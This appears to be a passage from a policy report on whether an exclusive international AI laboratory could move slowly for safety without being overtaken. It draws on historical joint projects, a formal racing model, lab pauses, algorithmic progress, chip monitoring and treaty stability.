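| CERN | Yes, its own director | Cash | 12 | Familiar for the small accelerator, new for the large one |
| ITER | Weak at first | Mostly parts | 7, counting the EU as one | Largely new |
| ELDO | No | Stages built by each country | 7 | Existing first stage, new upper stages |
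| Ariane | Yes, the French space agency | Cash | About 10 | Mostly familiar |
| Intelsat | Yes, Comsat | Cash | About a dozen | NASA had tested it |

A small number of founders doesn't explain the difference. ELDO had fewer founders than CERN, and so did ITER, unless each EU country is counted separately. Forethought argues plausibly that a small group made Intelsat's negotiations faster, but negotiating a treaty quickly is different from building something quickly. Familiar technology helped Ariane and Intelsat, but CERN built its large accelerator in six years using a method that was only months old when CERN adopted it, and ELDO failed despite starting with a nearly finished first stage.

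Project speed correlates better with having a lead manager and cash contributions. All three fast projects had both, and the two slow ones had neither, at least at the start, so these cases cannot show which matters more. The two may work only together, because a manager who controls the money can replace a bad supplier.

Five projects are also a small sample. If three of the five shared a feature by chance, there would be a one-in-ten probability that they were exactly the three fast ones. With four independent features of this kind to choose from, at least one would fit perfectly about a third of the time. The projects also differed greatly in difficulty. A fusion reactor of ITER's size would probably have been late under any management.

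The two rockets, Europa and Ariane, make the best comparison, because many of the same countries tried to build much the same thing within about ten years. Other things also changed between the two projects, since Ariane's engineers had learned from Europa's failures and France cared enough to pay most of the cost. European governments set up an earlier fusion machine than ITER, the Joint European Torus in England, in 1978 with cash, one site and its own director. It produced its first plasma in 1983, on time and close to budget. It was much smaller than ITER, but its record makes it less likely that the difficulty of fusion alone explains ITER's delays.

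The Joint European Torus also had a dispute over unequal pay, which might recur at an AI laboratory with seconded staff. Its British employees stayed on the payroll of Britain's atomic energy authority and earned much less than colleagues on European contracts. They fought over the difference in court for years.

Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to features such as a treaty, independence from industry, stable public money and a single site. ITER also has a treaty, public money and a single site, so these features may help but are not enough on their own. This limited evidence suggests that the founders of an AI laboratory would do best to contribute cash and let one director or contractor choose the suppliers, but it is too weak to predict that the laboratory would then be fast.

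### Rivals

None of these projects competed for staff with private labs like today's. CERN's competitors were mostly public laboratories. Physicists could earn more in America, but no company there offered them shares to do the same work. CERN's main rival also shared its best idea and sent people to help CERN use it, which OpenAI is unlikely to do for a competing laboratory.

ITER had no serious private rivals when its members signed the agreement, but it does now. Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026). None has yet built a working power plant, so it is too early to say they have overtaken ITER, but they can compete for its engineers.

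Ariane is the most encouraging case for a competing laboratory. In the 1980s and 1990s it competed with American rockets and won a large share of the world's commercial launches, with a company, Arianespace, handling the sales. But SpaceX, which makes most of its own parts and doesn't have to divide its work among countries, later took much of that market with cheaper, reusable rockets. Europe developed Ariane 6 to compete, but it first flew in July 2024, about four years late. A joint project could therefore keep up with established companies for two decades, but it could not keep up with a new company that moved much faster. The leading AI companies are more like SpaceX than like the rocket makers of the 1980s.

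Intelsat did face a strong private competitor at the start. The telephone company AT&T had told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system, and Forethought thinks this would probably have been the quickest route to an international network. The American government preferred a system that would also reach poor countries, so it gave the job to Comsat and let AT&T and other carriers buy half its shares. Intelsat then had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Regional satellites and fiber-optic cables later took much of its business, and its members privatized it in 2001. An exclusive AI laboratory would begin in a similar position, with governments holding back companies that could probably move faster.

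## Whether slowness would make a monopoly developer safer

Some supporters of an exclusive laboratory would be glad to hold faster companies back because, they argue, private labs cut safety work to stay ahead of one another. A developer without rivals could take more time to test its models and work on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend.

Anthropic has given some evidence for the first part of this argument. It had pledged to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research, but dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues in its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the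 pace". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, likewise describes intense pressure not to slow down alone. Companies have an interest in blaming competitors for choices they might have made anyway, but the signatories also asked Washington to back international work on tools for pacing the whole industry.

Experiments suggest the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were losing a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, and players reacted to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play a game of this kind, explains the rules. A safe choice moves a player forward one step and an unsafe one a step and a half, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk of a setback. After a hidden number of rounds, the leader wins a prize. The players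 risk far less than a company does, so the first experiment shows only that falling behind can make people reckless.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument into mathematical form. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

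Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

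s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n). The table shows the results of the formulas for all three information cases when μ = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
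| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, and the risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one. Armstrong and colleagues still consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

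The paper does not analyze a single team, but its model implies that a team with no rivals would choose complete safety (s = 1) and avoid disaster, because it would gain nothing by cutting precautions. This assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by accepting a lower score. In reality, nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI system completely safe at any speed. The paper's model also leaves out time, so it supports the case for having no rivals but not the case for being slow.

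Developers can have reasons to hurry even without rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for the benefits, the harm a developer's risks do to others, and the contest to be first. A monopoly would end the contest, but its members could still be impatient. Rival developers can also slow down without a monopoly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race. Faster safety research does not by itself stop them from racing, but fear of a future race can persuade both to hold back now.

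### Getting ahead in order to stop

Forethought wants a monopoly mainly for the freedom to pause. The very large training runs in its plan would bring AGI sooner, but the author would "gladly trade" that lost time for more control over development. With a big enough lead, the project could slow down during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves its own successors. Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months at a time could be hugely valuable then.

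How long the project can pause depends on its lead over foreign labs. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six to 12 months. A project that absorbed the American labs could therefore pause for at most six to 12 months before Chinese labs caught up, unless its larger training runs had extended its lead. Forethought's laboratory would need excellent researchers and many chips to extend its lead, so the doubts about its talent and speed still matter even if it has no lawful rival at home.

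MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* would go slowly from the start, so they depend less on being ahead and more on governments' patience. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also wants a long slowdown. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, the group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

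The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström goes further and wants development to stop. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that slowing to 50 would not be enough.

### Slowness by choice and by accident

A laboratory can be slow because its leaders decide to pause at a dangerous point, or because a budget is late, posts are unfilled or a vote has stalled. Only a deliberate pause reliably gives safety teams more time when they need it, because administrative delays can hold up safety measures as easily as a training run.

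Suppose an engineer finds a flaw that would let outsiders copy the model weights. Fixing it takes five days but requires unbudgeted equipment and a shutdown of the cluster. At a company, a manager approves both the same morning. At a treaty laboratory whose council has to approve them, the request waits about 45 days for the next quarterly meeting. If the chance of an attacker using the flaw is 1 percent a day, the risk of theft before the fix is complete is about 5 percent at the company and about 40 percent at the laboratory. Waiting for the council may also delay a training run by 45 days, which improves safety if the testers use the time. An emergency shutdown could face the same delay if only the council could order it.

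The founders could make stopping easier than starting. They could let the director take the cluster offline and spend from an emergency fund without prior approval, while new training runs would still need a vote. Forethought's kill switches work on this principle. But such rules do not help with late budgets or unfilled posts.

A shortage of talent can make a laboratory less safe as well as slower, because safety work needs some of the same people as training. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently shifted dozens of technical staff from making its models more capable to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. A laboratory with few experts could not reassign so many. The article also reports that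 Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security flaws it found in its own computer systems.

Suppose checking a new model takes 60 person-months. Twenty testers can finish in three months, but ten need six. If the council allows only three months, a team of ten will leave half of the checks undone.

Accidental delays also come at the wrong times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, the best time for a pause could pass while parliaments are still debating the treaty. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also describes political institutions as slow.

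### What Anthropic's delay has bought

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and ABC News reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

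Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modeling, Anthropic's delay to its training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods until January and use them in the delayed run.

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The table shows how much later each milestone would arrive if such waits applied throughout the period of rapid progress. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model, so the column is not an independent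 check.

| Waiting period | AI can fully automate AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These estimates measure how long the danger would be delayed and don't show how much the delay would reduce it. Anthropic's security staff do get six more weeks before there are new weights to steal, but the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can say how much safer the extra time will make it. Some people also doubt that Anthropic has given up much. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway.

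A pause by one company differs from a pause by a monopoly because the company's rivals keep working. If Anthropic were two months ahead of a rival and stopped all its research for six weeks, its lead would shrink to about two weeks, and the rival would reach each capability no later than it would have otherwise. If an exclusive laboratory did the same, lawful frontier AI would arrive six weeks later everywhere. But if the laboratory delayed only a training run, as Anthropic did, it too might gain only a few days.

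Another reader of StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to explain why Anthropic does not stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60 percent if someone else does. Dropping out would then make a good outcome less likely. A laboratory with a monopoly would face this choice only if someone ignored the ban.

### Impatient members and missing critics

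A monopoly's members may not let it slow down. Under Forethought's plan, they would receive a share of the profits, so every pause would delay their returns. The draft treaty does not require a two-thirds vote to start a training run, so the United States could order one alone, as long as it followed a safety policy that members had approved by a two-thirds vote.

Forethought could reduce the pressure by adding large training runs to that list. MAGIC's members would have less to gain from rushing because their treaty would make them wait for proof of safety. But members who lost patience could try to renegotiate either treaty.

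A monopoly would also lose the benefits of competition over safety. Amodei concedes that companies can race to the bottom, but says they can also race to the top. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. An exclusive laboratory would have no comparable employer to copy from or lose recruits to, and no other frontier developer to notice dangers its tests missed.

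Outside evaluators could provide some of the missing criticism. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company. A joint laboratory could give evaluators the same access, but they would also need the right to publish their findings or stop a training run. Otherwise, a treaty body with immunity from national courts could ignore them more easily than a company could.

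### The cost of waiting

Slower progress would also postpone medical and economic gains. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it fully, which resembles Forethought's plan. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

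A rough calculation shows why the length of the delay matters on this view. A little over 60 million people die each year, about 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent these deaths if it went well, but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A one-year pause that reduced this risk to 8 percent would be well worth it. But a 20-year wait like the one in *A Narrow Path* would not be worth it for people now alive, even if it removed the risk completely, because about 14 percent of them would die during the wait. If the risk were 50 percent, the same wait could easily be justified.

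People who also care about future generations can accept much longer delays, since extinction would prevent those generations from living. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out this perspective, according to a note at the start of its online version. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

A ban would postpone only the benefits of AI that require more general systems. MAGIC would allow specialized models, so companies could continue using them to look for new drugs.

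## Whether a slow monopoly would be overtaken

A ban removes an exclusive laboratory's lawful rivals, but someone could still ignore the ban, evade it or withdraw from it. How slowly the laboratory can work without being overtaken depends on how soon such a developer would catch up.

### Who could overtake it

A state outside the treaty would need its own chips, electricity and experienced researchers, all of which China has. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt. They think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If China paused too but nobody made other countries comply, they think the next closest developer would probably take a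 couple of years to catch up.

A member could also leave. Under Forethought's plan, half the project's computing would be in the United States. If the United States left and the kill switches failed, it would have as many chips as all the other members combined, and probably most of the staff. A member that cheated instead would have to hide chips from inspectors and keep its researchers quiet.

A hidden private project would face the same difficulties and would have no government to protect it. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. It would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform that many operations.

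Someone who stole the laboratory's weights would need the fewest chips, only enough to run the model. In 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a study that found even the best American data centers were vulnerable to such theft. The thief would match the laboratory on the day of the theft, then fall behind again unless they could train a successor. A stolen model that was good at AI research would help them train one.

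### How long a lead lasts

Researchers compare developers by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A developer that doubles its chips and finds a method three times as efficient has six times as much effective compute as before.

Suppose the laboratory starts with R times an outsider's effective compute. The laboratory's grows by a factor of a each year and the outsider's by a larger factor, b. The outsider draws level after t years, when (b/a)ᵗ = R, so

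t = ln(R) / ln(b/a)

If b is no larger than a, the outsider never catches up. The figures in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Outsider | R | b | Lead if the laboratory grows 1.5-fold a year | Lead if it stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock of chips, methods improve threefold a year | 100 | 3 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| The same, but methods improve tenfold | 100 | 10 | 2.4 years | 2.0 years |
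| The same, but the ban slows methods to twofold | 100 | 2 | 16 years | 6.6 years |
| Large state that also adds chips | 10 | 15 | 1.0 year | 0.9 years |

The last row combines a threefold improvement in methods with fivefold growth in training compute, the recent growth rate for the largest models according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In the first row, where the laboratory grows 1.5-fold, a bigger head start would help less than slower growth by the outsider. Raising R from 100 to 1,000 would add 3.3 years before the laboratory is overtaken, while slowing the outsider from threefold to twofold growth would add more than nine.

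Growth of 1.5-fold a year would be very slow by today's standards. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and both companies are also improving their methods.

The formula predicts when the outsider would pass the laboratory, but the outsider could become dangerous before then. In the first row, the outsider takes 4.2 years to reach the laboratory's starting level, however fast the laboratory has moved since. If a model at that level could cause a catastrophe, the laboratory's lead would help only if it could use its better models to find the outsider or defend against it.

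### How fast training methods improve

An outsider that can't get more chips depends on algorithmic progress, so b is roughly the rate at which training methods improve. The threefold rate in the table is an older estimate that covers only pretraining. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability released at different times and finds that the compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year. Individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

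Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a best guess of tenfold, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Its author says he might give a different guess on another day.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a leader's existing capabilities falls, which is the better measure for an outsider. It finds a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025 and expects about 20-fold in the following year, though anything from twofold to 200-fold would be unsurprising. At 20-fold a year, a laboratory that stood still would lose a hundredfold lead over an outsider in about a year and a half.

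Some of that speed comes from distillation, which requires access to a better model. A laboratory could deny outsiders this shortcut by keeping its models to itself, but not if it sold access to fund itself. The falling price of running models is a separate trend that makes stolen weights cheaper to use but does not show how soon an outsider could train its own model.

### Whether outsiders would slow down

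All these rates come from a period when companies could run very large experiments and hire whomever they liked. Under a ban they could do neither, and there is some evidence that progress would slow.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern techniques from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the techniques they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

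Most of the gain they could explain came from two changes that help more as models grow. One was replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, on which today's language models are built. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In their experiments, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An outsider limited to small training runs would get much less from discoveries like these.

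The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate to 10²³. Epoch AI also thinks much recent progress came from better training data, which a small team may be able to produce without a large cluster.

Outsiders might also replace big experiments with more thinking, by people or by AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data from AI companies and gets opposite answers. In one, research labor substitutes well for compute. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, extra labor achieves almost nothing without extra compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still calls the evidence mixed. After a ban, outsiders would still have at least the open-weight models already on people's computers to help with their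 research.

Moving top researchers into the laboratory would also slow outsiders, but the laboratory could not employ everyone capable of frontier research. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. A laboratory with 3,000 staff might leave most of them looking for other work, and a hidden project would need only a few.

Average rates can also mislead, because some discoveries come all at once. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads toward superintelligence, as well as large training runs. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

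### Chips and ideas that pile up

A slow period can lead to a burst of faster progress later, a problem known as overhang. If companies keep buying chips while the treaty bars their use for frontier training, they could start training on all of them the day the treaty collapsed. Progress that would have taken years might then take weeks.

The clearest version of this objection is aimed at *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies still train the models, but in data centers that both governments can inspect. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the deal would hold back software while total compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion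 about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute would therefore take about two weeks. In 2040 it might take less than a day.

An exclusive laboratory would create the same danger if it moved slowly while its members kept building data centers for permitted AI. The usual reply is to cap chip production as well. A cap is more practical for chips than for most goods because so few factories can make them. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from an American security think tank, notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, so a country that broke the cap could not quickly produce chips in large numbers. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* thinks that heavy limits on chip supply could often provide 15 to 30 years of extra time by themselves, even if methods kept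 improving.

The AI Futures Project chose not to cap compute because a cap would make it easier for a hidden project to catch up. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that methods leak to hidden projects and chips do not. If the declared stock of chips grows 100-fold while a hidden project's stays the same, R, the ratio between them, rises from 100 to 10,000. Under a cap, it stays at 100. The founders would have to decide whether they feared a cheat catching up more than the whole treaty collapsing.

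The parties to a deal could also let the stock of chips grow and arrange to destroy it if the deal failed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches controlled by the rival power. It also describes putting new data centers in third countries, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's chips without attacking its territory.

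None of this would stop ideas from accumulating inside the laboratory. Its staff would spend years developing methods that nobody outside had seen, and if the treaty ended, they could take what they remembered to whoever paid the most.

### Monitoring as a substitute for speed

The laboratory could work as slowly as it liked if inspectors could find every large cluster, but real monitoring would miss some. Alexander (2026) reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the AI Futures Project expects governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and electricity use. In a follow-up, the group estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence if it started diverting chips a year before a deal.

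Present export controls let through far more than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. But these controls did not include inspections inside China or a register of each chip's location, both of which the proposed treaties would include.

If the laboratory used half the world's AI chips and a cheat hid 1.4 percent, R would be about 36. If the laboratory's methods then stayed the same while the cheat's improved threefold a year, the laboratory's lead would last just over three years. For the lead to last ten years, the cheat's methods could improve by no more than about 1.4-fold a year. The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, so it evidently assumes that such a project would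 improve slowly, start far from that point, or both.

A longer race also gives inspectors more chances to find a cheat's project. If they had a 20 percent chance of finding it each year, a project that needed 4.2 years would go undetected 39 percent of the time, and one that needed ten years only 11 percent. Monitoring therefore both reduces the chips a cheat can use and adds a risk of detection in each extra year the project takes.

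Monitoring gets harder over time, however, because inspectors have to watch smaller clusters as training methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Scher and colleagues would leave 16 chips unmonitored, which now need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After two more years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months.

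The laboratory's own success could also make monitoring harder. Once there is a model that is dangerous merely to run, inspectors have to check what people run on their chips as well as what they train. Hausenloy and colleagues also warn that a safer technique, such as getting the same ability from a smaller model, could make the largest models more powerful if it leaked. A slower laboratory would produce less that could be stolen and used.

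### Slowness as a reason to leave

Members might accept a slow laboratory for five years but resent it after fifteen. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. He points out that the strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that any agreement on AI should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. A treaty with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 40 percent chance of collapsing within ten years and a 64 percent chance within twenty.

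Slowness could raise that annual chance. A government that paid billions a year and got little back would find it harder to defend the ban at home, especially if it suspected others of cheating. The member with the most chips would have the least to lose by leaving. If it hosted half the chips, R would be about 1, so the others would have no lead.

A member might even sign to slow the others down. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert Chinese project less than a 10 percent chance of success and infers that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader replied that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its project failed, because the deal would still hold back the United States.

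Some of these pressures are manageable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for governments to decide together what each may do with its compute. A joint laboratory would at least have a council and voting rules for making those decisions. It could also give members useful results early. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC begin with specialized scientific systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and share the results with every member.

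### China outside and China inside

If China stayed outside, the laboratory could not be slow for long without being overtaken. In the last row of the table, a large state starts ten times behind and catches up in less than a year if the laboratory stands still, which is not far from the six months in MIRI's draft treaty. Export controls could extend the laboratory's lead to about 18 months if they cut the growth of China's training compute from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year.

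Forethought hopes the laboratory would avoid being overtaken by doing larger training runs and offering benefits to countries that stop frontier training. If China refused those benefits, the laboratory would have to grow about as fast as Chinese companies or be overtaken by them.

If China joins, the laboratory's most capable potential rival is no longer outside the agreement. The remaining countries have far fewer chips and researchers, and Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring nearly all of them into the agreement. The laboratory could then move slowly for several years without being overtaken, as in the first and third rows of the table.

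After the United States, China would also become the member best able to leave or cheat. The two countries would each want their own inspectors in the other's data centers, and a laboratory that shared its methods with both would train the staff of two possible successors. Alexander thinks China might still agree, because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States would give up its lead, and Forethought left China off its list of founders because it assumed Washington would not accept China's inclusion.

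### Whether anyone should be exempt

Some supporters of a ban think the laboratory should not exist, however slowly it works. They want to cap compute because nobody, including an international body, knows how to build very powerful AI safely. If training above the limit is unsafe, it is unsafe for the laboratory too, and if it is safe, governments will ask why their own projects can't do it. They also think the public would accept a rule with no exceptions more readily than one that exempted a favored group.

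Scher and colleagues take nearly this position. Their proposed treaty would halt dangerous AI development for everyone, possibly for decades. They mention a globally monitored project only as one of several conditions that governments might set for lifting the restrictions, along with years of proven success in alignment research.

MAGIC's designers can answer that their laboratory would also stop if it could not prove its next model safe, so MAGIC and a ban without exceptions may forbid the same training runs in practice. The exemption would then matter mainly because it affects who judges the proof. Under MAGIC, people whose careers depend on building the next model would at least prepare the proof, and the members waiting for results would judge it. Under a ban without exceptions, governments would have to change the treaty before the model could be trained, which would be slower and more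 public.

A total ban also removes the problem of staying ahead, since there is no laboratory to overtake and no new weights to steal. But it depends entirely on monitoring. If a hidden project succeeded, nobody else would have a model of similar strength to respond with. Governments would also have to keep members in the ban without offering them a share in anything new. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest if a modest lead would help contain a violator, and weakest if the first dangerous model is likely to cause a catastrophe whoever builds it.
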